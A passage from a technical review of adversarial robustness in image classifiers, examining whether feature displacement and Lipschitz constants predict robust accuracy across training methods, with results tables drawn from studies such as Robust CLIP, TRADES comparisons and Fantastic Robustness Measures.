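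Normalisation also lets the scale of feature displacement vary between models. If the weights before a batch normalisation layer become ten times larger, the standard deviation that the layer divides by also becomes ten times larger, so the layer's output stays practically the same. Displacement measured before the layer can therefore have almost any scale, while displacement measured after it depends on the layer's learned multiplier.

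Scale is a particular problem when the training objective penalizes displacement itself. A penalty on ‖h(x+δ) − h(x)‖² is meant to make the features more stable, but dividing all features by 10 and multiplying the head's weights by 10 would reduce the penalty a hundredfold with no gain in robustness. Weight decay discourages this by penalizing large head weights, but training could still shrink the features by a smaller factor. A network trained with such a penalty may therefore have a small displacement because its features are more stable, which would help against an attack, because they are smaller, which would not, or both.

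### Neural collapse under three training methods

Training methods also differ in how they arrange the classes in feature space. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described a pattern called neural collapse in networks trained well beyond the point where they classify every training image correctly. The features of each class converge to the class average. Measured from the overall average, the class averages become equally long and spread out as widely as possible, forming the corners of a regular simplex. The cosine between any two of these C averages is −1/(C − 1), which gives an angle of 96.4° for ten classes. Each row of the head points in the same direction as its class average, and the network comes to predict the class whose average is nearest.

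Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, studied how attacks affect this shape. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks for 400 epochs, using standard training, adversarial training and TRADES. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10 and ten-step PGD attacks at 8/255.

In the standard networks, Gaussian noise of similar size hardly disturbed the simplex, but after the attack, the class averages no longer formed any regular arrangement when the images were grouped by true class. When the attacked images were grouped by the label the network now predicted, the averages pointed in nearly the same directions as the clean averages of those classes, though their lengths varied. The features had moved from the corner of the correct class to near the corner of a wrong one, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". This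 was not obvious in advance, because the attack only maximised the loss for the correct class.

If ten class averages are equally far apart and each lies at a distance R from the overall average, any two are 1.49R apart, and the boundary between them lies halfway, at 0.75R. An attack that moves the features from one class average to another moves them about twice as far as needed to change the label. Two standard networks could both have zero robust accuracy and differ in displacement by any factor because one has a larger R.

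With adversarial training, the networks reached 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images. The features of each set formed a simplex, and the two simplices coincided, although the attacked features were more widely scattered around the corners. In these networks, an attack moves the features within a class's own cluster, so displacement depends on the size of the cluster and no longer on the distance between classes.

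TRADES networks also fitted the training data but showed no neural collapse, and Su and colleagues conclude that neural collapse is not necessary for robust classification. Relative to the variance between classes, the within-class variance was roughly ten times as large as after adversarial training, on both clean and attacked images, which corresponds to distances about 3.2 times as large. Dividing displacement by the distance between classes would therefore not make the two methods comparable, because the same fraction of that distance can be large relative to the class clusters of an adversarially trained network but small relative to those of a TRADES network.

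These findings all describe training images. On test images, neural collapse did not appear even without an attack, and the robust networks were further from it. Their robust test accuracy was below 40% because both adversarial training and TRADES overfitted during the long training. Robust accuracy is measured on test images, so the corners and clusters explain why the methods could give different displacements, but not how large the difference will be on a test set.

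### Movement that the head ignores

Suppose a head with two features and two classes chooses the first class whenever the first feature is above 3, and gives the second feature no weight. A clean image of the first class has features (5, 4) in both model A and model B, and the worst perturbation moves them as follows:

| | Attacked features | Displacement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (2, 4) | 3.0 | Changes |
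| Model B | (4, 12) | 8.1 | Stays |

Model B's features move more than twice as far as Model A's, but almost entirely parallel to the boundary. Dividing by the length of the clean vector would not help, since that length is the same in both models. The angle also makes B look less robust here, at 32.9° compared with 24.8° for A.

With ten classes, the label depends on at most nine combinations of features, so the features of a large network can move in many directions without changing the label. How much of this harmless movement remains after training depends on the objective. Adversarial training and TRADES constrain the features only through the logits, so they do not penalise movement that leaves the logits unchanged. A penalty on the distance between feature vectors applies equally in every direction, so it can make the displacement much smaller by suppressing movement that would never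 have caused an error.

### Distance from the original CLIP embedding

Comparing image encoders raises another problem, the reference point, which is the vector from which distances are measured. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar vectors, called embeddings. To classify an image, CLIP embeds a short phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on those particular classes.

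Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compared two ways of making the image encoder robust. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, is adversarial training on ImageNet labels, with the cosines as logits. FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses no labels. With φ₀ for the original encoder and φ for the new one, its objective is:

FARE: minimise the average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x+δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

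So the attacked embedding has to stay close to the clean image's original embedding. Because this target is fixed, the encoder also can't reduce the penalty by shrinking all its embeddings.

They trained each method at 2/255 and at 4/255 and measured the squared distance from the original clean embedding for 500 ImageNet images, both clean and attacked. The attack used 100 steps at 4/255 to maximise this distance. The table lists these distances beside the robust accuracies they report for the same budget, on ImageNet and averaged over 13 other datasets. Those accuracies come from two of AutoAttack's attacks on 1,000 images per dataset.

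| Encoder | Squared distance, clean | Squared distance, attacked | Robust accuracy, ImageNet | Robust accuracy, 13 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 | 16.6% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 | 33.3% | 32.4% |

The original CLIP has by far the largest attacked distance and no robust accuracy, so the measure easily separates it from the other four encoders. Among the six pairs those four form, the encoder with the smaller attacked distance has the higher robust accuracy on ImageNet in only one, the pair of FARE encoders. It has the higher average robust accuracy on the other datasets in three pairs, which is no better than chance. TeCoA at 4/255 has the largest distance of the four and the best robust accuracy on ImageNet.

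At 4/255, TeCoA's embeddings of clean images already lie at a squared distance of 292.7 from the originals, 87% of the value under attack, so most of the distance does not come from the attack. TeCoA's training does not penalize this distance because the loss depends only on cosines. As Schlarmann and colleagues note, multiplying each image's embedding by a different positive number would not affect the loss. Doubling every embedding, for example, would move them all far from the originals without changing any predicted label.

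The table only bounds the feature displacement ‖φ(x+δ) − φ(x)‖, which would be measured from each encoder's own clean embedding. By the triangle inequality, its root mean square under this attack lies between the difference and the sum of the square roots of the two distances in the table. The range is 1.2 to 35.4 for TeCoA at 4/255 and 2.2 to 15.9 for FARE at 4/255. These ranges overlap too much to rank the encoders.

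Subtracting the clean distance from the attacked distance does not give the displacement, whether or not the distances are squared. The differences between the squared distances are 34.3 for FARE at 4/255, 42.3 for TeCoA at 4/255, 65.0 for TeCoA at 2/255 and 71.2 for FARE at 2/255, which exactly matches the order of robust accuracy on the 13 other datasets. The differences between the square roots have a different order, which exactly matches the order of robust accuracy on ImageNet. Four encoders have only 24 possible orders, so a formula picked after seeing the results can easily fit by accident.

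Distance from the original embedding is informative when a downstream model still relies on that embedding. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, feeds the output of CLIP's encoder to a language model tuned to the original encoder's output. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder without retraining the rest. On clean images, LLaVA's average score over four captioning and question-answering tasks was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 and 65.0 with FARE at 2/255 and 4/255, and 61.6 and 55.2 with TeCoA at the same budgets. Ranking the encoders by clean distance, smallest first, gives the same order. Clean distance therefore indicates how well an encoder can replace the original, which is FARE's purpose, but it is a poor substitute for displacement.

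### A different attack for every model

Researchers usually measure each model's displacement on perturbations computed for that model. This makes sense in principle because robust accuracy also depends on each model's own worst case. But the attack may come close to the worst case in one model and fall far short of it in another, as it probably did in Saito and Roy's squared-error network. A model with masked gradients can then appear to have small displacement and high robust accuracy, and the two mistaken results would seem to support each other.

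A mismatch also arises when the attack targets one part of the network and the measurement is taken at another. Su and colleagues built simple classifiers from intermediate layers by assigning each image to the class with the nearest average. In the standard networks, classifiers from early layers labelled about 40% of attacked images correctly, although the full networks labelled none correctly. Classifiers from the layers of adversarially trained networks scored lower. Su and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. The attack only had to change the final head's prediction, and in a standard network it could do so while barely changing the early layers' activations. An attack aimed at the early classifier would probably lower the 40%.

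Using the same attacked images for every model does not make the norms comparable, because a model's features may hardly move under perturbations computed against another model but move a long way under perturbations computed against it. Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbations at 4/255 against LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, which reduced its captioning score to 3.1. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 105.3 on the same images, about as high as on clean ones. When they attacked this version directly, it scored 40.9.

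### Comparisons that remain possible

Displacement can still rank models whose features have to move about equally far to change a label. These distances only have to differ by less than the displacements do. For example, if model A's features move 20% less than model B's, they cover a smaller share of the distance to the decision boundary as long as A's boundary is less than 20% closer than B's. The comparison also assumes that a similar share of the movement is towards the boundary, that the attacks are about equally effective, and that the models have similar clean accuracy.

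These conditions are most plausible for models that share an architecture, a dataset and a training method and differ only in the random seed, the training budget or the strength of a penalty. In Rupa's experiments, the standard deviation of the feature length at collapse was below 8% of its mean for a given architecture and dataset, as long as the activation function stayed the same. Su and colleagues adversarially trained networks at 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 and attacked all of them at 8/255. The measures of neural collapse on attacked training images improved steadily with the training budget. Of the two FARE encoders, the one with the smaller attacked distance has the higher robust accuracy on ImageNet and on the other datasets. The order is reversed for the two TeCoA encoders, even though they share a method, because the distance from the original CLIP does not measure how far their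 own features move.

Norms can be incomparable even between models trained with the same method. Cross-entropy keeps enlarging the margins as training continues, so an early and a late checkpoint of one network can differ in scale almost as much as two networks trained with different losses. Changing the activation function can also shift the scale. To check for such changes, one can compare the models' head row norms, along with their average feature length and median logit margin on the same clean images. If these differ by 5% between two checkpoints and displacement differs by 50%, scale is unlikely to explain the gap. If they also differ by 50%, the displacements alone do not show which checkpoint is more robust.

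## Lipschitz estimates set against robust accuracy

Several studies have estimated local Lipschitz constants of trained networks and compared them with robust accuracy. Most measure the constant at the network's outputs instead of its features, so it includes the effect of the head. Rescaling the features and adjusting the head to match therefore leaves the constant unchanged. It still depends on the scale of the outputs, because multiplying every logit by 10 makes it ten times larger without changing any prediction.

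### Ten ways to train one network

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, estimated this empirical constant for each network:

(1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖∞

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all the outputs, and the denominator is the largest change in any colour value. For each test image, a ten-step search similar to PGD looks for the x′ with the largest ratio. The constant is the average of these ratios.

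For CIFAR-10 they trained a WideResNet-40-10 in ten ways, once each, with a budget of 0.031. Besides standard training, adversarial training and TRADES, they used three other methods. Gradient regularisation penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Local linearity regularisation penalises the loss for departing from a straight line near each image. Robust self-training adds a weighted loss on attacked images to the loss on clean ones. (It was designed to use unlabelled images as well, but Yang and colleagues left these out to keep the comparison fair.)

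They measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD and with a multi-targeted attack, which runs a separate 20-step search towards each wrong class. The table is sorted by Lipschitz constant, smallest first. The numbers after TRADES and robust self-training are the weights on their robustness terms.

| Training | Constant | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
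| TRADES, 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 46.05% |
| Robust self-training, 0.5 | 20.67 | 85.11% | 39.58% | 38.17% |
| TRADES, 3 | 22.42 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 44.53% |
| Robust self-training, 1 | 23.15 | 84.61% | 40.89% | 39.29% |
| Robust self-training, 2 | 23.80 | 83.87% | 41.75% | 40.06% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% | 42.11% |
| TRADES, 1 | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 42.22% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% | 19.15% |
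| Local linearity regularisation | 94.68 | 91.44% | 22.05% | 14.58% |
| Standard | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that local Lipschitzness "appears mostly correlated with adversarial accuracy". This fairly describes the ten networks as a group, but not the seven most robust ones. Under the multi-targeted attack, the network with the smaller Lipschitz constant has the higher robust accuracy in 34 of the 45 pairs. However, 24 of those 34 pairs include at least one of the last three networks in the table, which are far less robust than the others. Among the first seven, the network with the smaller constant is more robust in only 10 of 21 pairs, which is no better than chance, and the network with the second-smallest constant has the lowest robust accuracy.

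Two networks can also have almost the same constant and very different robust accuracies. The constants of the networks trained with gradient regularisation and with TRADES at a weight of 1 differ by 2%, but their accuracies under the multi-targeted attack differ by 23 percentage points. Only about 4 of those points could come from the difference in clean accuracy. The rest must come from something the constant doesn't measure, such as the size of the margins or how much of the movement is towards a wrong class.

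A theorem in the same paper shows why the margin is needed. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues construct a classifier with one output per class, equal to the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the smallest output. For any clean image, the correct class has an output of 0 and every other class has an output of at least 2. A perturbation smaller than r changes each output by less than 1, so the correct class still has the smallest output. The proof uses both the slope limit of 1/r and the margin of 2.

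In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, which would allow r = 0.106, more than three times the standard budget. Each of the ten outputs could then change by up to 9.4 per unit of input. The empirical constant sums these changes over the outputs, so it could be as high as 94, more than three times as large as any of the first seven in the table. Yet if unseen images are separated equally well, this classifier is perfectly robust at the standard budget.

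### Changing the method and changing one setting

Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on MNIST with two architectures, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of ImageNet classes). The next table covers the same seven versions of adversarial training, robust self-training and TRADES. It gives the number of pairs in which the network with the smaller constant has the higher robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack.

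| Dataset and network | Correct pairs out of 21 |
|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-10 | 10 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 13 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-40-10 | 16 |
| MNIST, larger network | 19 |

The total is 65 of 105, or 62%. (The paper gives two different results for adversarial training on SVHN, and the other one would raise that count to 17.) Each network comes from a single training run and many of the accuracies are close together, so chance could explain some of the variation between rows.

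The two MNIST networks still differ strikingly, even though they share the data, the training methods and the attack. TRADES with a weight of 6 gave the smallest Lipschitz constant in both, but its robust accuracy was the highest in the larger network (98.73%) and the lowest of the seven in the smaller one (93.54%). In the smaller network, its clean accuracy was 97.54%, about 2 points below that of adversarial training, and the attack also reduced it by more.

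On Restricted ImageNet, robust self-training with a weight of 1 and TRADES with a weight of 1 had nearly equal robust accuracies, 79.33% and 79.46%. Their estimated Lipschitz constants were 366 and 2,145.

The constant was more reliable when only one setting changed. Yang and colleagues retrained some of the networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 together, this gives eight pairs of networks that share a robust training method and differ only in dropout. The one with the smaller constant had the higher robust accuracy in all eight. Dropout didn't always help, so this is more than a record of steady improvement. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

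| Training | Constant without → with dropout | Robust accuracy without → with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 26.23 → 31.59 | 42.11% → 41.31% |
| Robust self-training, 2 | 23.80 → 34.45 | 40.06% → 38.66% |
| TRADES, 3 | 22.42 → 14.69 | 44.53% → 46.38% |
| TRADES, 6 | 13.05 → 8.13 | 46.05% → 49.72% |

Even among models trained with the same method, the Lipschitz constant does not always rank robust accuracy correctly. Across the five combinations of dataset and network, varying only the TRADES weight gives 15 pairs of models, and the constant ranks 12 of them correctly. For robust self-training, it ranks only 6 of 15 correctly. On CIFAR-10, a larger weight in robust self-training raised both the constant and robust accuracy. One possible reason is that TRADES directly penalises changes in the outputs, whereas a heavier loss on attacked images also rewards larger margins, which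 usually come with larger outputs.

### Constants in the hidden layers and at the output

Croce and colleagues checked the relationship on networks from many research groups, including some trained with extra data. For each of 256 images, they ran a 50-step search for the two points within 8/255 of the image that give the largest ratio. The estimate above differs slightly because it requires one of the two points to be the clean image.

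They first compared the WideResNet-28-10 networks in the RobustBench collection, measuring the Lipschitz constant at every layer. The standard network had the largest constant throughout. Two of the most robust networks had the smallest constants at the output, but in the middle layers their constants were the largest after the standard network's. Ranking the networks by their middle layers would therefore place these two next to the standard network, which is the least robust.

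Croce and colleagues suggest that the activation function may be responsible, since those two networks use Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU. They also repeated the measurement after scaling each layer's output to length 1, so that only changes in direction counted. All the robust networks then had constants of the same order of magnitude at every layer. This supports the view that much of the earlier difference came from the scale of the features, but it does not rank the networks. The ten robust networks of this architecture that could be downloaded from their leaderboard range only from 54.92% to 62.76% in robust accuracy, and constants of the same order of magnitude can still differ severalfold.

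A second comparison plots the Lipschitz constant at the output against robust accuracy for networks of different architectures, a subset of a collection that then held 39 CIFAR-10 networks for the ℓ∞ budget. Croce and colleagues see "a clear relationship" and take it as confirming the earlier findings, but they report no correlation coefficient. One advantage over the comparison by Yang and colleagues is that the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, not from the kind of search used to estimate the constant.

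The Lipschitz constant may not track robust accuracy across different architectures, even when the training method stays the same. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained 125 versions of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The standard network has three stages of five residual blocks each, and they tried every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks per stage. The standard design ranked 45th in accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half as many parameters as the standard design.

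The five most robust networks all had a last stage of only one or three blocks. To find out why, Huang and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant that Yang and colleagues had defined. They also measured perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted label the attack can't change, whether or not that label is correct. When they made the last stage shallower or narrower, the constant fell and stability rose. Robust accuracy also rose, until the network became too small to learn the task.

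They disagree in two other experiments. Narrowing the second stage lowered the constant of the whole network but improved neither stability nor robust accuracy. In the other experiment, Huang and colleagues took a network with a narrow last stage and multiplied all its widths by a common factor:

| Width factor | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
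| 0.25 | 1.07 | 80.61% | 50.90% | 63.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.27 | 84.31% | 54.07% | 64.1% |
| 1 | 17.05 | 87.00% | 54.99% | 63.2% |
| 1.5 | 38.33 | 87.68% | 55.33% | 63.1% |
| 2 | 68.12 | 88.12% | 55.35% | 62.8% |

The narrowest network had a much smaller constant and better stability, but the lowest robust accuracy in the table. Robust accuracy is the share of images that are both stable and correctly classified, so the extra stable images must have been ones the network already got wrong. The last column shows that the attack left about the same fraction of correct predictions intact at every width. Most of the difference in robust accuracy therefore came from clean accuracy, and the constant gives no information about clean accuracy.

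Huang and colleagues compared a standard WideResNet-34-12 with a redesigned network of similar size that had wider early stages and a narrower last one. The redesigned network had larger Lipschitz constants in its first two stages but a smaller one at the output. With adversarial training, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.03%, compared with 49.18% for the standard design. With TRADES, the figures were 53.46% and 51.83%. Ranking the two networks by their early constants would have given the wrong order, as with the Swish networks.

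Their theoretical bound can't settle such cases. For a fully connected network with random Gaussian weights, they prove that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

Π over layers j of (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ the standard deviation of its weights. If the weights keep the same spread, doubling every width multiplies each factor by √2, so the bound for 34 layers grows by a factor of about 130,000. Trained networks don't follow this pattern closely. Narrowing the first stage lowered the constants within that stage but not the constant of the whole network.

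### Robust accuracy and the robust generalisation gap

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, carried out the largest of these studies, with 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks. Their main target was not robust accuracy but the robust generalisation gap:

gap = robust accuracy on training images − robust accuracy on test images

Robust test accuracy and the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images can rank networks in opposite orders. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Yang and colleagues, the standard network classified no training or test images correctly under PGD, so its gap was zero. The adversarially trained network classified 93.45% of training images and 43.51% of test images correctly under PGD, a gap of 49.94 points. A measure that predicts a small gap may therefore be a poor guide to which network is safer to use.

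Kim and colleagues varied eight settings: the architecture (ResNet-18 or one of two WideResNets), the training method, the number of attack steps in training, the optimiser, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The training methods were standard training, adversarial training, TRADES and MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently. They evaluated all the networks with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images ranged from 0 to 70 points, and the best robust accuracy on test images was 65%.

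They then computed measures from five families on the training images. These were weight norms, margins, smoothness (including the empirical constant of Yang and colleagues), flatness (how little the loss or error changes when the weights do) and gradient norms. For each measure they calculated the Kendall rank correlation τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. An appendix repeats the analysis with robust accuracy on test images as the target:

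| Measure on training images | τ with the gap | τ with robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| KL divergence between clean and attacked outputs | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Norm of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Average probability margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.60 |

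A τ of −0.40 means that the network with the smaller Lipschitz constant had the higher robust accuracy in about 70% of pairs. The constant predicted robust accuracy better than the product of spectral norms did, which is consistent with the evidence that layer norms are weak indicators of a network's behaviour near real images. The KL divergence between the output probabilities on clean and attacked images did slightly better than the constant. The margin on attacked images did best of the five measures, as expected, because a positive margin means that the network still classifies the attacked image correctly, which makes the measure close to robust accuracy on the training set.

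The signs in the first column mean that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants had larger gaps. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own networks and suspected that the methods that make a network smooth also make it generalise worse. Kim and colleagues objected that fewer than 20 models supported this. When they kept only networks with a cross-entropy loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, the correlation between the constant and the gap went from −0.23 to 0.04. The original correlation therefore came largely from mixing networks that had learned to resist attacks on the training set with networks that had not.

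Kim and colleagues examined the settings in two ways. In the first, they changed one setting at a time, kept the other seven fixed, and averaged τ over all such comparisons. For the constant and robust accuracy, the averages were:

| Setting that changes | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Attack steps in training | −0.70 |
| Early stopping | −0.64 |
| Optimiser | −0.58 |
| Architecture | −0.46 |
| Training method | −0.44 |
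| Extra data | −0.33 |
| Batch size | −0.32 |
| Data augmentation | −0.28 |

When a setting has only two options, each comparison gives one pair, which the constant orders either correctly or incorrectly. An average of −0.70 therefore means that it ordered 85% of pairs correctly, and −0.28 means 64%. The constant was good at detecting the effect of training with ten attack steps instead of one, but only moderately good at detecting that of data augmentation. In the dropout experiment it ordered all eight pairs correctly, probably by chance.

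The second analysis fixed one setting and let the other seven vary. Fixing the training method strengthened the correlation only from −0.40 to −0.45 on average, which suggests that differences between methods were not the main obstacle. Fixing the architecture left it at −0.39. Networks trained with the same method can still differ in architecture, data and length of training, each of which can change their margins or clean accuracy. Fixing early stopping weakened the average correlation to −0.31, and the correlation differed widely between networks trained with and without early stopping. Checkpoints from different stages of training are therefore risky to compare, even when everything else matches.

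Kim and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the value of robust accuracy, not just the order of the models. The regression with the Lipschitz constant explained 16% of the variance, and the one with the best measure, a flatness measure on attacked images, explained 48%. The corresponding figures for the gap were 87% and 89%. They concluded that robust accuracy on test images may be harder to predict than the gap.

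They extended the study of the gap to more than 100 RobustBench models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They named margins and the gradient norm as the measures that were consistent across the three datasets. But the gradient norm had been one of the weaker predictors of robust accuracy among the 1,344 networks, although it was one of the better predictors of the gap.

### One attack behind both numbers

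Most of these studies use PGD or a similar method to estimate both the Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy. As with displacement, gradient masking can then make the estimated constant too small and the measured robust accuracy too high, so the two wrong estimates appear consistent with each other.

The most extreme example comes from networks trained against single-step attacks. Li and Yu (2022) studied catastrophic overfitting in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*. When it occurs, such a network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks while its accuracy under the single-step attack keeps rising. They compared several methods on CIFAR-10, all with ResNet-18 at 8/255, including their own method, SEAT, and "flooding", which stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level.

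| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 78.0% | 50.1% | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| TRADES | 81.0% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 46.4% |
| SEAT | 79.4% | 55.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% |
| SEAT with flooding | 78.9% | 56.1% | 50.9% | 45.8% |

Using FGSM alone would rank the first network as by far the most robust, although its robust accuracy is zero. PGD reveals that failure but still gets a closer comparison wrong. Both versions of SEAT beat TRADES under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, but lose to it under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used 10 steps, which is an even weaker test.

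SEAT penalises the difference between the loss on an attacked image and a straight-line prediction from the gradient at the clean image. Li and Yu argue that this should also reduce the local Lipschitz constant of the loss. Their bound on the constant has two terms, the departure from the straight line and the slope of the line, and the penalty acts directly on only the first. A loss that rises steeply in a straight line would incur no penalty but could still have a large constant.

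The choice of attack can affect the correlation between Lipschitz constants and robust accuracy, as two networks in the experiment by Yang and colleagues show. The network trained with local linearity regularisation had a constant more than three times as large as the one trained with gradient regularisation, yet it scored slightly higher under ten-step PGD, 22.05% to 21.32%. Under the stronger multi-targeted attack it scored 14.58%, well below the other's 19.15%, as the constants would predict. The stronger attack did not improve the constant's predictions among the seven more robust networks, whose order was the same under both attacks.

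Kim and colleagues considered AutoAttack but estimated that running it on all their networks would take at least a year on six GPUs. As a check, they computed the gap with both PGD and AutoAttack for 30 RobustBench models and found an almost linear relationship, with two exceptions. This supports using PGD to compare the gap across a wide range of networks, but it is weaker support for comparing models whose robust accuracy differs by only one or two points, as is common near the top of the leaderboard. None of their 1,344 networks exceeded 65% accuracy on test images under PGD. The best CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard now do better even under AutoAttack, so the correlations found in the 1,344 networks may not hold for today's most robust models.

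## Feature displacement set against robust accuracy

Comparisons of feature displacement with robust accuracy give conflicting results. In some sets of networks, those whose features move less under attack have higher robust accuracy, but in others they have lower robust accuracy. Several defences made a network's outputs on clean and attacked images nearly equal but left it with almost no robustness.

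### Penalising and pruning the features that move

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, argue that distortion of the internal features is the leading cause of adversarial errors. They define the vulnerability of a feature as its average change under attack, which is its neuron sensitivity. For a whole network, the vulnerability is:

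V = average, over all layers before the logits, of the mean neuron sensitivity in each layer

Madaan and colleagues try to lower V in two ways. They add a penalty, λ · V, to the loss on clean and attacked images. They also train a mask that switches off some features, using a prior that favours keeping few of them. They train the mask to minimise the loss on attacked images, which they expect to remove the features that distort most.

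They compared eight methods, with five runs each, on a small convolutional network for MNIST and a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack was 40-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two. Each cell gives vulnerability, then accuracy under attack:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with mask and penalty | 0.019, 56.21% | 0.035, 22.35% | 0.017, 91.31% |
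| Adversarial, with weight pruning | 0.034, 47.37% | 0.060, 19.65% | 0.041, 88.47% |
| Bayesian pruning, clean images only | 0.037, 14.30% | 0.067, 3.12% | 0.091, 0.00% |
| Adversarial, from a pretrained network | 0.041, 52.25% | 0.071, 19.86% | 0.412, 88.26% |
| TRADES | 0.045, 52.08% | 0.065, 21.21% | 0.037, 89.67% |
| Adversarial | 0.050, 49.85% | 0.079, 19.07% | 0.045, 88.03% |
| Standard | 0.077, 13.79% | 0.143, 2.81% | 0.129, 0.00% |
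| Adversarial, Bayesian network | 0.267, 51.87% | 0.446, 19.40% | 0.364, 88.44% |

The network with both the mask and the penalty has the lowest vulnerability and the highest accuracy on every dataset, but its training reduced V directly, so it is a poor test of whether V predicts robustness in general. The five other networks trained on attacked images form 10 pairs. The less vulnerable network is the more accurate one in 5 of these pairs on CIFAR-10, 7 on CIFAR-100 and 8 on MNIST. Some of these accuracies differ by less than the variation between runs.

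Bayesian pruning is the clearest exception to the order. On CIFAR-10 its features move less than those of the adversarially trained network (0.037 against 0.050), but its accuracy under attack is 14.30% against 49.85%. Averaging over all features probably explains much of this. A feature switched off by the mask is zero on every image, so it adds nothing to V. About 76% of the units in the pruned network are zero. If the average includes them and every layer lost a similar share, the surviving features moved by about 0.037/0.24, or 0.15, which is twice the standard network's average. The same calculation gives 0.08 for the network with the mask and penalty, more than the 0.050 of ordinary adversarial training. Pruning can therefore lower a network's average displacement without reducing the displacement of any remaining feature.

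The adversarially trained Bayesian network breaks the order in the other direction. On CIFAR-10, its vulnerability is more than five times that of ordinary adversarial training, yet it is slightly more accurate. Some of the feature displacement may be random, because a Bayesian network samples its weights and its features can differ between two passes over the same image. Random sampling can't explain the result for the pretrained network on MNIST, whose vulnerability is nine times that of ordinary adversarial training at almost the same accuracy. The more likely cause there is a difference in the scale of the features, which V doesn't correct for.

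The accuracies are also uncertain. The standard VGG-16 keeps 13.79% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured 0.1% for a standard VGG-16 at a nearly identical budget. Running PGD for 1,000 steps still left 13.68%, so the attack was probably getting stuck. Madaan and colleagues cite the same stability under more steps, along with a smooth loss surface, as evidence that their own defence does not merely obstruct the attack. The standard network's result shows that stability under more steps is weak evidence, because a stuck attack does not improve when it runs for longer.

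### A reversed ranking on handwritten digits

Ismalej and colleagues report that the same defences can rank in opposite orders by displacement and by accuracy. They trained 48 small networks on the same 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had standard training, and the other 45 had adversarial training, one for each combination of three attacks, five budgets and three random seeds. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the batches, so the spread between seeds does not include the effect of choosing different training images.

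All three attacks take a single step along the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels:

FGSM: δ = ε · sign(g)

ℓ2 attack: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

ℓ∞ attack: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖∞

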